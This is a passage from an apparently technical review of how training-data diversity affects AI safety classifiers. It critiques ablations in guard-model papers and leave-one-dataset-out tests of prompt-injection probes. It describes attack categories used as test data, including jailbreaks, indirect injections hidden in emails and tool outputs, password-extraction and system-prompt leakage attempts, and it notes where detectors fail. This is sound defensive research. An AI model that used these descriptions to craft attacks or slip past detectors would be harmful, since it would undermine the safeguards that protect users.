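The mixed classifiers also trained on about 30% more examples than the translated-only ones, because each classifier went through its training set once. The gain could therefore come from more data of any kind. A fairer comparison would replace 0.43 million translated items with natural ones and keep the total at 1.47 million.

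Labelling could also favour the natural data. GPT-4o produced the test labels for two of the four datasets in the multilingual group, XSafety and MultiJail, and was also the sole judge of the natural training data. Kumar and colleagues labelled both datasets twice, following the policies of two different guard models, so these datasets supply eight of the group's twelve scores. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's judgements has an advantage on such a test even if it is no better at finding harm.

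However, PolyGuard's results could understate how much natural data helps a classifier that has none, because the translated-only condition already included some. WildGuardMix contains 1,888 natural prompts, or about 32,000 items across 17 languages. These are the same prompts that raised WildGuard's score on ToxicChat by 10.3 points. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding a large amount of natural data to a small amount, and the first few thousand natural prompts could be much more valuable than the next few hundred thousand.

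### Removing poor translations

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether errors in the translated data do harm. Two open models had produced the translations, one for nine languages and the other for the rest. The quality was uneven, especially in long texts. GPT-4o graded a sample of chatbot responses that the first model had translated into Spanish. It rated 34% as entirely correct and 5% as bad, and found a few errors in most of the others.

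Grading the full training set with GPT-4o would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate its grades. This grader matched GPT-4o on 82% of held-out items and found 73% of the bad translations. They then removed the translations it marked as poor and retrained the two larger classifiers. Qwen2.5 got worse on most datasets, and Ministral got better.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that garbled translations resemble the messy text in toxicity benchmarks and so prepared Qwen2.5 for it. But Ministral was tested on the same benchmarks, so the explanation should apply to it too. Removing the natural data had also made Qwen2.5 worse on most datasets, while its effect on Ministral was mixed. Perhaps Qwen2.5 needed more examples of any kind and Ministral didn't. The opposite results may also be due to chance, since each comes from a single run. Either way,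 they give developers little reason to pay for cleaner translations.

### A later ablation with uniform labels

Choi and colleagues avoid one of PolyGuard's problems, because removing part of their training data doesn't change the labelling standard. A panel of three language models from different companies labelled all of it. Their guard model, ExpGuard, is meant to catch harmful requests disguised by the jargon of finance, medicine and law. One example is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" (reductions in an asset's value to allow for risk) in asset evaluations. The training set has 19,907 synthetic items from these three fields, 27,887 items from earlier human-written datasets, and 8,859 natural ones.

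| Component removed | Prompts, public benchmarks | Prompts, specialised test set | Responses, public benchmarks | Responses, specialised test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 92.7 |
| Natural | 84.1 | 93.2 | 77.9 | 92.3 |
| Human-written | 81.3 | 93.4 | 73.9 | 92.3 |
| Specialised synthetic | 85.1 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 92.0 |

Removing the natural data (real user conversations) lowered F1 for prompts on the public benchmarks by 1.6 points. This drop is probably more than chance, although it is measured from the best of three runs on the full training set. Measured from the mean of those runs, it is 1.3 points. Removing the human-written data (prompts that paid workers wrote for earlier datasets) lowered F1 by 4.4 points, but there was three times as much of it. Per thousand items, the two kinds of data contributed about equally.

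The public average covers six benchmarks, including ToxicChat. If ToxicChat accounted for the whole decline, its score would have fallen 9.6 points, close to the 10.3 that WildGuard lost. The average can't show whether the decline came from ToxicChat alone or from small drops on all six.

On the specialised test set, natural data barely changed the score on prompts (93.3 to 93.2), while removing the specialised synthetic data lowered it by 8 points. Thousands of real conversations evidently didn't help the classifier recognise harmful requests in professional jargon. ExpGuard is in English only, so its results can't show whether natural conversations in many languages would help with languages that the synthetic data doesn't cover.

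### Robustness or resemblance

In these ablations, natural data helped most where the test resembled it. When Kumar and colleagues added natural data to the training of the two larger PolyGuard models, performance improved more on ToxicChat than on any other benchmark. They attribute this to ToxicChat's similarity to the natural conversations, and they also describe the two outside groups as "somewhat in-distribution" with the natural data. ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both contain messages to public chatbot demos from April 2023, so some of the gain could come from contamination, meaning that test items were in the training data.

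For Ministral, ToxicChat may account for the entire gain on the Patronus AI group. An average gain of 0.22 points over eight datasets adds up to less than 2 points, so if recall on ToxicChat rose by 2 points or more, average recall on the other seven fell.

Synthetic data can produce the same effect. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a guard model for the gaming platform Roblox and an ablation that removes its synthetic training data, leaving only the public datasets. F1 fell from 79.6 to 20.3 on Roblox's own benchmark and from 70.3 to 49.2 on OpenAI's public moderation benchmark, which wasn't designed around Roblox's policies. So the synthetic data seems to have helped beyond the benchmark it most resembled, and by more than natural data did in any of the averages above. Both drops may be so large partly because of how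 much training data the ablation removed.

Choi and colleagues found that even the style of synthetic text matters. A 7-billion-parameter model had written the responses in ExpGuard's training data. They replaced these with responses from a stronger 24-billion-parameter model, keeping the same proportion of safe and unsafe labels. F1 for responses rose from 92.7 to 94.5 on their specialised test set but fell from 78.5 to 74.3 on the public benchmarks. They attribute the fall to the many public benchmarks that contain responses from older or smaller models, which the weaker model's writing resembles. The 4.2-point fall is seven times as large as the fall on the same benchmarks when all the natural data was removed.

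From the domain adaptation bound, we would expect a classifier to improve when its training data resembles the data it will be used on, and many developers need exactly that improvement. A company with a general-purpose chatbot will get messages much more like those in ToxicChat than like the synthetic requests in WildGuardMix, so ten points on ToxicChat matter more to it than a stable average across benchmarks. For a bank's chatbot, however, ExpGuard's results suggest that the developer should put the effort into examples from banking.

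The best sign that natural data helps on text unlike itself comes from a model trained only on natural data. On the eight datasets in the Patronus AI group, natural-only Ministral averaged 85.76, compared with 77.29 for the model trained on the mixture, despite training on less than a quarter as many examples. Summed over the eight datasets, that lead is about 68 points. The model trained on the mixture already caught 97% of the unsafe items in ToxicChat, 91% in BeaverTails and 97% in Salad-Data, so these three can account for at most 15 points of the lead. At least 52 must come from the other five datasets, an average of more than 10 points each. Those five contain toxic text in English, Ukrainian, Thai and Portuguese, including online comments and tweets, which look little like conversations with a chatbot.

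Training on natural conversations may therefore have helped Ministral recognize toxic language in other settings, and the translated data may have diluted this effect. Sexual content and insults are probably more common in both natural chat and online comments than in WildGuardMix, which would make chat and comments more alike than their formats suggest. However, the small Qwen2.5 scored 2.6 points lower when trained only on natural data than when trained only on translated data. The Patronus AI score also excludes safe text, so natural-only Ministral may have caught more toxic comments only because it flagged more text overall.

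## Experiments with translated, synthetic and reformatted data

Researchers who create varied training examples, instead of adding natural conversations, can change one thing at a time, such as an example's language, its format or a single detail of a picture. This makes it easier to tell which kind of variety helps, as long as the test data is new in the same respect.

### Translation and cultural adaptation

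Plain translation, which PolyGuard relies on, carries over references that mean little elsewhere. Few people in India would ask how to fake a US Social Security card. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, tried to fix this at the chip company NVIDIA. They turned an English dataset of about 33,000 items into Nemotron-Safety-Guard-Dataset-v3, which has 386,661 items in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Chinese. Their pipeline has four steps:

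1. A language model separates generic items from those tied to a particular culture. A question about how to rob a house is generic, while the one about Social Security cards is cultural. About a quarter of the items are cultural.
2. Another language model rewrites the cultural items for each target culture, still in English. For India, the Social Security card becomes an Aadhaar card, the national identity card. Four models then vote on whether the new version is safe, and the researchers keep it only if the vote matches the original label.
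3. Google Translate converts everything into the eight other languages.
4. Two filters remove bad translations. One translates each item back into English and drops it if a guard model labels the two English versions differently. A question about picking a lock might come back as a question about opening one, which is harmless. The other filter drops translations that a language model rates below 3.5 out of 5.

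The researchers added 10,000 synthetic English jailbreaks with responses and translated those too. The adapted items make up about 14% of the training set and the jailbreaks about 26%.

To measure the effect of each addition, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on successive versions of the data. The scores below are averages over eight F1 scores from six benchmarks, in the nine training languages. The English-only model is an earlier NVIDIA classifier built on the same base model.

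| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| English only | 64.2 |
| With translations | 81.7 |
| With cultural adaptation as well | 82.8 |
| With synthetic jailbreaks as well | 83.1 |
| With quality filtering as well | 84.2 |

Translation accounts for 17.5 of the 20 points. On RTP-LX, a benchmark of toxic prompts, the English-only model had an F1 of 97 in English and 25 in Arabic. After the model was trained on translations, its F1 stayed at 97 in English and rose to 86 in Arabic.

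Cultural adaptation added 1.1 points, but the cultural content may not be the reason. About four-fifths of the gain came from two of the eight scores, PolyGuard's test prompts (+4.0) and XSafety (+3.0). PolyGuard's test prompts were translated without cultural adaptation, and the score on their English versions rose nearly as much (+3.7). On RTP-LX, which human translators prepared with culturally specific toxicity in mind, F1 fell by 0.5. The clearest sign of a cultural benefit is that F1 rose from 93.0 to 94.8 on the adapted prompts in NVIDIA's own test set, but the same pipeline produced both those prompts and the training data.

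The synthetic jailbreaks show the same pattern more strongly. They raised prompt F1 by 3.0 points on a test set of similar jailbreaks, but by only 0.3 points on the average of the eight scores. Removing synthetic data lowered the scores of Roblox's classifier far more, but NVIDIA's classifier already had about 250,000 other training examples.

The benefit of quality filtering is also doubtful. About four-fifths of its gain came from MultiJail, XSafety and Aya Red-teaming. The recall and F1 that Joshi and colleagues report for Aya are consistent only if precision is 100%, which implies that the test contains no safe prompts. The same is true of MultiJail and XSafety in every language except English, so these scores don't measure false alarms. On the four scores from NVIDIA's and PolyGuard's own test sets, which include safe text, the gains and losses from filtering cancel out. The filtered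 model may simply flag more text as unsafe. Kumar and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from removing poor translations.

### Languages absent from training

In a separate experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained classifiers on two to twelve languages and tested each on 17.

| Training languages | NVIDIA prompts | NVIDIA responses | PolyGuard prompts | PolyGuard responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
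| 2 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 70.7 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 84.3 | 84.2 | 78.6 | 73.3 |
| 6 | 84.8 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 71.6 |
| 9 | 85.0 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 73.1 |
| 12 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 73.2 |

Adding Arabic and Japanese to English and Hindi raised F1 by 4 to 8 points, and further languages added very little. Each language adds another copy of the dataset, so the classifier trained on four languages also had about twice as many training items as the one trained on two. Training on four languages with half as many items in each would separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data.

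These averages mix languages the classifier trained on with languages it didn't, but the two can be separated for the nine-language model. If this is the model NVIDIA released, it averaged 85.2 on NVIDIA's test prompts in its nine training languages. The average over all 17 languages is 85.0, so the eight new languages must average about 84.7. By the same calculation, the new languages average about half a point lower than the training languages on NVIDIA's responses and PolyGuard's prompts, and half a point higher on PolyGuard's responses.

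This classifier therefore scores almost as well in a new language, but it seems to score several points lower on data from a new source. In the nine training languages, it scores 79.3 on PolyGuard's test prompts, compared with 84.7 for PolyGuard. On responses from NVIDIA's test set, it scores 5 points higher than PolyGuard. Each classifier's advantage on its own test set probably comes partly from different labelling policies, which translation would not fix.

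The new languages include Italian, Dutch, Czech, Korean and Hebrew. All have plenty of text online, so Llama had probably learned to represent their meaning before its safety training. The result may not hold for languages that are rare in the base model's training data.

### One case in several formats

The same harm can appear in a chat message or deep inside a trace, the log of an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a database). Guard models trained on chat can do very badly on traces. For example, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 85 on the prompts in the WildGuardMix test set but only 10 on ATBench, a benchmark of agent traces.

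In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap by training Qwen3Guard on the same cases in several formats. They took 1,000 cases from public datasets, including WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, and kept the original prompts and responses. They then used a language model to generate conversations, single-agent traces and multi-agent traces from these cases. The resulting dataset has 8,482 items, 71% of them traces.

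"Same case" is a loose description, because the generator's instructions are to write a new safety case that keeps properties such as the type of failure and the difficulty, without copying the source's content. For example, one unsafe trace shows an agent choosing a malicious tool, while another from the same source example shows a reviewing agent ignoring a privacy warning. The dataset therefore has more varied content than 1,000 reformatted cases would.

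The training loss has three parts:

loss = classification + 0.3 × contrastive + calibration

The classification term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The contrastive term applies to the model's representation of each text, which is a list of numbers. It pulls together the representations of items with the same case and label, and pushes other items away. This term would be high if the model represented a chat message and a trace very differently just because of their format.

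The calibration term compares the model's confidence on one item with the probability it assigns to the correct label on other versions of the same case. If the model is 95% confident about a prompt but assigns only 60% probability to the correct label on the matching traces, the loss goes up. Overconfidence counts twice as much as underconfidence.

Pham and colleagues tested the result, UniGuard, on three benchmarks. ATBench contains agent traces in a layout that doesn't appear in the training data. In PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, each example comes with a policy, and UniGuard has to judge whether the behaviour breaks it. Its training data contains no such policies.

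| Model | ATBench F1 | PolicyGuardBench F1 | DynaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Trained with the classification term only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| UniGuard | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| UniGuard without single-agent traces | 62.4 | 60.5 | 73.8 |
| UniGuard without multi-agent traces | 63.1 | 63.2 | 73.8 |
| UniGuard with added policy data | 66.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |

UniGuard gained 45 points on average. Ordinary training on the data in new formats accounts for 32 of those points, and the contrastive term accounts for most of the rest. Performance on ordinary prompts and responses fell by only 0.35 points.

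These gains probably overstate how much better UniGuard is at telling safe traces from unsafe ones. Qwen3Guard's F1 of 4 to 10 means that it flagged almost none of the unsafe traces, so just flagging more traces would have raised the score a lot. On a benchmark where half the items are unsafe, flagging everything gives an F1 of 67, about what UniGuard achieves on ATBench. UniGuard does appear to have learned something about harm in traces, because its F1 rises to 75 on the 73% of ATBench items where it is most confident. But it is hard to say how much it has learned without recall and false positive rates.

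Traces mattered most in the ablations that removed one format at a time. Removing prompts, responses or conversations lowered F1 by less than 0.4 points on every benchmark, while removing single-agent traces lowered it by about 4 points on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench. However, single-agent traces are 47% of the dataset, so removing them also took away far more data. No run removed both kinds of trace, so the ablations don't test whether training on chat formats alone can prepare a classifier for agent traces. Qwen3Guard's own scores suggest that it can't, at least with ordinary training.

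Adding policies from PolicyGuardBench's training set raised F1 by 5.5 points on that benchmark but by only 0.4 on DynaBench, even though DynaBench also tests whether a classifier can follow a policy.

The calibration term hardly changed F1, but it made the model's confidence more reliable on new formats. Pham and colleagues chose a confidence threshold at which the model classified at least 80% of cases in their development data itself, and sent the rest to a human or a stronger model. Under the same rule, UniGuard classified 73% to 78% of cases in the three new benchmarks with the calibration term, but only 34% to 42% without it.

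### Fewer examples and a different task

Some results suggest that a classifier needs surprisingly few examples. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The training data were explanations that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote for each item in WildGuardMix, given the correct label. The table shows average F1 on seven safety benchmarks.

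| Training examples | Passes through the data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.4 |
| 500, mean of four random samples | 5 | 74.6 |
| 500, one random sample | 50 | 82.8 |
| 5,000, mean of four random samples | 5 | 84.0 |
| Full training set | 5 | 84.1 |

Models trained for 50 passes over 500 examples performed within 3% of those trained on the full set. But Llama comes within 8% before any safety training, so the benchmarks leave little room for a large difference. With only five passes, the models trained on 500 examples did worse than Llama without safety training. Fifty passes over 500 examples amount to 25,000 training steps on single examples, the same as five passes over 5,000, and the two results differ by only 1.2 points. Most of the five-pass models' shortfall therefore came from too little training, and only a small part from too few distinct examples.

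The 500-example experiment by Sreedhar and colleagues tests how many examples a classifier needs. They present the result as an answer to whether training data needs to be diverse, but it provides little evidence on that question because a random sample of a varied dataset is still varied. Their 500 examples would include roughly 435 synthetic items, 55 human-written ones and 11 prompts from real users, with a mix of plain requests and jailbreaks. Comparing 500 examples from a single harm category with 500 from all of them would test diversity directly. DeepSeek-R1's explanations, at about 300 tokens each, also give the model far more to learn from than 500 labels would.

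WildGuard did much worse on ToxicChat without its natural prompts. Here, the model trained on 500 examples had only about 11 such prompts, yet it scored 73.2 on ToxicChat, slightly above the 72.5 of the model trained on all the examples. WildGuard used an older base model and no written reasoning. Newer models may already handle ordinary chat well enough that natural prompts add less, though this is only one sample.

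Sreedhar and colleagues tested variety more directly by adding training data for another task. They used 1,080 dialogues in nine domains, each with instructions about which topics a chatbot may discuss, and the model had to judge whether the user had strayed from those topics. The researchers then tested their models on two benchmarks of unfamiliar safety policies, some of which contradict ordinary rules by, for example, allowing slurs in a game.

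Average F1 on these benchmarks rose from 87.1 to 89.3 for a model trained on WildGuardMix, from 86.1 to 87.2 for one trained on a different safety dataset, and from 83.4 to 84.5 when the base model was Gemma 3 4B. The extra data didn't come from either benchmark, so this is better evidence of transfer than UniGuard's gain from added policies. Both the dialogues and the benchmarks require a model to read and apply a set of rules, and that skill may have carried over. The improvement is small, however, and for the first model nearly all of it came from one benchmark, where scores varied by about 2 points when the researchers repeated the test.

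### Pictures that differ in one detail

Unsafe pictures in a small dataset may also differ from safe ones in lighting, setting or other harmless details, and a classifier can learn to rely on those details instead of the unsafe content. *SAFETYPAIRS* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with pairs of pictures that are nearly identical except for the unsafe detail.

The researchers started with real unsafe pictures from the LlavaGuard dataset, which includes an explanation of why each one is unsafe. GPT-4o wrote an instruction for removing the unsafe part, such as a weapon or an insulting gesture, and an image-editing model carried it out. GPT-4o then checked each edit by answering yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the remainder by hand, which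 left 1,510 pairs of original and edited pictures.

The pairs are harder to classify than ordinary pictures from LlavaGuard. Without extra training, eight vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, were 0.2 to 5 points less accurate on the pairs. Their most common mistake was to call both pictures in a pair safe.

Helbling and colleagues then trained linear probes on the outputs of four image models, using between 2 and 32 examples per class. Adding edited safe versions of the unsafe pictures improved both F1 and AUC. This fits the theory's prediction that harmless examples are especially useful when they share irrelevant features with harmful ones. However, the edited pictures also made the training set larger, which may explain some of the benefit. The test pictures came from LlavaGuard, like the originals, so the experiment doesn't show that the probes improved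 on pictures from other sources.

Editing in only one direction could create a new shortcut. Every edited picture in the training set is safe, so a probe might learn to treat traces of the editing software as a sign of safety. This shortcut wouldn't hurt the probe's performance on LlavaGuard's originals, but it could cause the probe to miss unsafe pictures made or altered with AI.

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues tested image safety classifiers on real and AI-generated pictures and found that differences in quality, style and layout between the two made the classifiers less effective. Helbling and colleagues warn that fully AI-generated datasets may not cover the unsafe pictures that exist in the real world, which is one reason they started with real ones.

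Of these methods, translation has the strongest evidence of generalizing to unseen data, but only for widely used languages. Reformatting cases as agent traces helped with new trace layouts and with policies absent from training, and the topic dialogues helped less with new policies. The contrast pairs have been tested only on pictures from the same source as the training pairs, and the synthetic jailbreaks and cultural adaptation helped most clearly on test data produced by the same pipelines as their training data.

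## Tests that hold out a whole dataset

New training data usually helps most on test sets that resemble it. To measure how the diversity of training data affects performance on unfamiliar text, researchers therefore need a test set from a source not used in training. The simplest way to get one is to leave an entire dataset out of training. Hate-speech researchers were doing this by 2018. Classifiers that did very well on test data from their own datasets often did much worse on data from other datasets.

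### Hate-speech detectors on other datasets

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews seven studies that trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. The main results are in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts. Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) trained two neural networks on one collection of tweets and tested them on another, and the scores fell by more than 30 points. Swamy and colleagues (2019) did the same with BERT, an early language model from Google, and its scores fell by between 2 and 30 points.

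Some of the starting scores were also too high. Arango and colleagues (2020) found that the developers of one leading detector had extracted features from the training and test data together. The developers of another had duplicated posts from the rarer class before splitting the data, so copies of the same post could end up in both the training and test sets. Both detectors lost around 30 points on a different dataset.

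Part of these losses may come from conflicting labels. Fortuna and colleagues (2020) compared the average meaning of the words in each class and found that the "hate speech" class in one popular dataset was far in meaning from the "hate speech", "racism" and "sexism" classes in another.

Researchers disagreed about which training data transfers best. Swamy and colleagues attributed good transfer to a high share of abusive posts. Wiegand and colleagues (2019) got the best transfer from the datasets with the lowest share of abusive posts, and attributed it to explicit abuse and less biased sampling. *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Generalizability with Emotion Knowledge* (2023) mentions that detectors may also transfer poorly because they overfit to the few users who wrote much of a dataset. A later comparison of ten datasets, *Empirical Evaluation of Public HateSpeech Datasets* (2024),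 again found that a detector's performance on the other nine depended on which one it was trained on.

Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, tested whether training on many datasets at once helps. They merged 13 datasets into 83,230 English tweets and trained four language models in three ways: on the single dataset that worked best for that model, on a mixture of all the datasets that was the same size as that single dataset, and on the full training collection. They scored the models by macro-F1.

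| Model | Test data | Best single dataset | Mixture of equal size | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 12 test sets | 58.3 | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| | New tweets | 58.6 | 69.2 | 61.0 |
| TimeLMs | 12 test sets | 61.0 | 64.0 | 70.7 |
| | New tweets | 59.3 | 70.6 | 63.7 |
| RoBERTa | 12 test sets | 60.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 |
| | New tweets | 53.8 | 78.3 | 56.2 |
| BERT | 12 test sets | 57.2 | 61.4 | 67.9 |
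| | New tweets | 50.7 | 60.9 | 50.7 |

Averaged over the 12 test sets, training on the mixture beat training on the best single dataset by 3 to 10 points when the training sets were the same size. But the mixture includes training tweets from all 12 sources, while a model trained on one dataset is tested on 11 sources it hasn't seen. These averages therefore show the benefit of including the test sources in the training data.

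Some individual gains are also less impressive than they look. On a dataset about prejudice against East Asians, BERT scored 49.3 after training on everything and 19.8 after training on the best single dataset. But 746 of the 767 test tweets there are hateful, so a detector that flagged every tweet would also score 49.3.

The new tweets are a better test of generalization because Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected them separately in 2022. Training on the full collection gained at most 4.4 points over the best single dataset. The small mixture gained 10 to 25 points with between 11 and 51 times fewer tweets than the full collection. But the researchers also gave the small mixture equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets. That balance may explain much of the gain, so the result isn't strong evidence that variety matters more than quantity. The test also has only 171 tweets, with labels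 from one annotator. Only 20 are hateful, so finding one more of them raises recall by 5 points.

### LODO and ordinary cross-validation

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, tested detectors of malicious prompts with leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, which is stricter than ordinary cross-validation. One dataset in Fomin's benchmark contains 10,000 harmless emails from the energy company Enron.

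In five-fold cross-validation, a researcher shuffles all the data, splits it into five parts, trains a classifier on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Each classifier therefore trains on about 8,000 of the 10,000 Enron emails and is tested on the other 2,000. In leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, the classifier trains on every dataset except Enron and is then tested on all 10,000 Enron emails. The researcher repeats this for each of the other datasets.

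The benchmark has 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, and indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or other document for an AI agent to read. Fomin merged two password datasets for the LODO tests, which left 17. The main classifier is a probe that uses the activations at the last token of the user's message.

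Probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation, 0.997 on the official test splits that six of the datasets provide, and 0.912 under LODO. The chance that a random malicious prompt scores below a random benign one was therefore 0.4% in cross-validation and 8.8% under LODO. Fomin repeated the comparison on other models, and across four of them the gap between cross-validation and LODO ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

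The LODO figure is harder to interpret because it pools scores from 17 different probes. If the probe trained without Enron gives generally higher scores than the one trained without AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, then some benign emails will rank above harmful requests even though no single probe scored both. Part of the 8.4-point gap on Llama could come from such differences in scale between probes. Averaging a separate AUC for each dataset would avoid this, but AUC needs both malicious and benign prompts, and 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one kind.

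Holding out only the attacks is a much easier test. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. Its developers held out one of four attack families at a time, and AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false positives. However, the benign prompts for training and testing came from the same pool, so a detector could get the same result by learning to recognize that pool and flagging everything else. Such a detector might flag harmless prompts from any other source. LODO tests for this by holding out benign datasets as well.

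### Gaps for individual datasets

Six datasets have official test splits, so Fomin could compare a probe that had trained on the same source with one that had not.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
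| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (overridden instructions) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

An average gap would hide most of the differences between datasets. A probe does almost as well on SafeGuard without training on it, perhaps because other datasets contain similar attacks or even near copies. Deepset's small gap is less informative, because its test split has only 116 prompts and the probe got a fifth of them wrong even when Deepset was in its training data. The largest gap is on Jayavibhav, where half the prompts are benign, so single-class datasets cannot fully explain the gaps.

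Conflicting labels may also cause part of the drops, as they did for hate speech. Some of the datasets contain harmful requests and others contain attempts to override instructions, and the benchmark counts both as malicious. If Jayavibhav's creators drew the line between malicious and benign in an unusual place, a probe could learn it only from their labels. C in the domain adaptation bound would then be high, and more varied text would not lower it. Relabelling the 17 datasets under one policy would show how much of the gap comes from conflicting labels.

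Including a type of attack in the training data did not ensure that the probe recognised that type in other datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but when Fomin held each one out of training, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. HarmBench also includes requests that come with a longer context, which may partly explain its lower rate.

Enron produced most of the false alarms. The probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of its emails, compared with 0.4% to 7.6% of the prompts in the four other benign datasets. This fits the earlier example with template attacks and harmless emails, but with the formats reversed. Without Enron, the training data still contains about 10,000 malicious emails from an injection contest, along with emails from BIPIA, a set of hidden instructions that is 95% malicious, so an email is nearly always a sign of an attack. Fomin didn't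 test this explanation, but an easy test would be to add harmless emails from another company to the training data and measure the false positive rate on Enron again.

Results on one dataset can also vary widely with the model and with the layer and token the probe uses, so a high score on one held-out dataset is poor evidence that a probe will work on another. InjecAgent contains malicious instructions inside the output of an AI agent's tools. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 98.9% of these attacks without having trained on the dataset, while a probe on another of the models caught none. Moving Llama's probe from layer 31 to layer 19 lowered its accuracy on BIPIA from 63% to 7%, and moving it from the last token of the user's message to the last token of the whole input lowered recall on the injection contest from 71% to 29%.

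Using a larger model raised accuracy only slightly. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B averaged 82.5% to 83.0% accuracy under LODO, compared with 81.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Replacing the linear probe on the smaller model with a small neural network reduced AUC from 0.912 to 0.841. The neural network may have ranked unseen prompts worse because a more flexible classifier can fit more rules that agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere.

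### Thresholds on unseen data

A classifier can rank new prompts well and still fail because its threshold is wrong. Fomin used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, which gave an F1 of 0.793 over all the held-out predictions. A threshold of 0.01 would have given 0.848. The best threshold for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 for Jayavibhav. A developer cannot know the best threshold for a new source without labelled examples from it.

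The choice of threshold explains some failures better than others. On Jayavibhav, the ideal threshold would have improved F1 by less than one point, so the problem is that the probe ranks prompts badly or that the labels conflict. On BIPIA, it would have improved F1 by 17 points, but that gain is weak evidence that the probe detects malicious prompts well, because 95% of BIPIA is malicious and flagging almost everything gives a high F1. The probe's AUC on BIPIA was only about 0.65.

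Fomin also compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with two of Meta's classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, after adjusting the probe's threshold to match each classifier's false positive rate. The table gives the share of each type of attack that the classifiers caught.

| Classifier | False positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
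| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe, under LODO | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe, under LODO | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |

The probe had an AUC of 0.912, but at a false positive rate of 0.4% it missed about four in five jailbreaks. Its training data excluded the source of each test set, whereas Meta trained Llama Guard 3 without that restriction. This makes the probe's lead over Llama Guard 3 on injections more impressive, although Meta designed Llama Guard to find harmful content in conversations.

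Prompt Guard's perfect score on password extraction warrants more caution. Every item in that dataset includes the same instructions to protect a secret password, and none is benign. A detector that flagged those instructions and ignored the user's message would also catch 100% of the attacks.

Others have started to evaluate detectors with these problems in mind. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) choose one threshold for all 16 of their benchmarks, capping false positives at 1%, and use LODO as one of ten checks on their detector. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests released prompt-injection detectors on several datasets, each representing a different shift, such as instructions hidden in a document or harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

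### Do shortcuts explain the gap?

Fomin suspected that the probes relied on shortcuts that identify the source dataset. The investigation of this had four steps.

Fomin first checked whether the datasets are recognisable by training a classifier to identify the source of each prompt. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets. Ben-David and colleagues used a similar method to estimate the distance between domains, and by that measure these datasets are very far apart. This doesn't prove that a probe for malicious prompts uses the same information, because emails and password games are about different things and any good representation of text would separate them.

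Next, Fomin looked for individual features that depend on one dataset. A single number in a layer's activations usually reflects several unrelated things, so Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, and about 47 are active for a typical token. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as toxic role-play or mentions of explosives.

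A linear classifier gives each feature j a weight, w_j. Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset i in turn and calculated how much of the weight remained in the worst case:

retention of feature j = minimum over all datasets i of (w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier and 0.06 when Jayavibhav is removed. Its retention is at most 0.06 / 2.0, or 3%. These weights are only an illustration, but Fomin did find one feature with a retention of 3% when Jayavibhav was missing. A feature that always keeps nearly all its weight has a retention close to 100%, and one whose weight changes sign has a negative retention.

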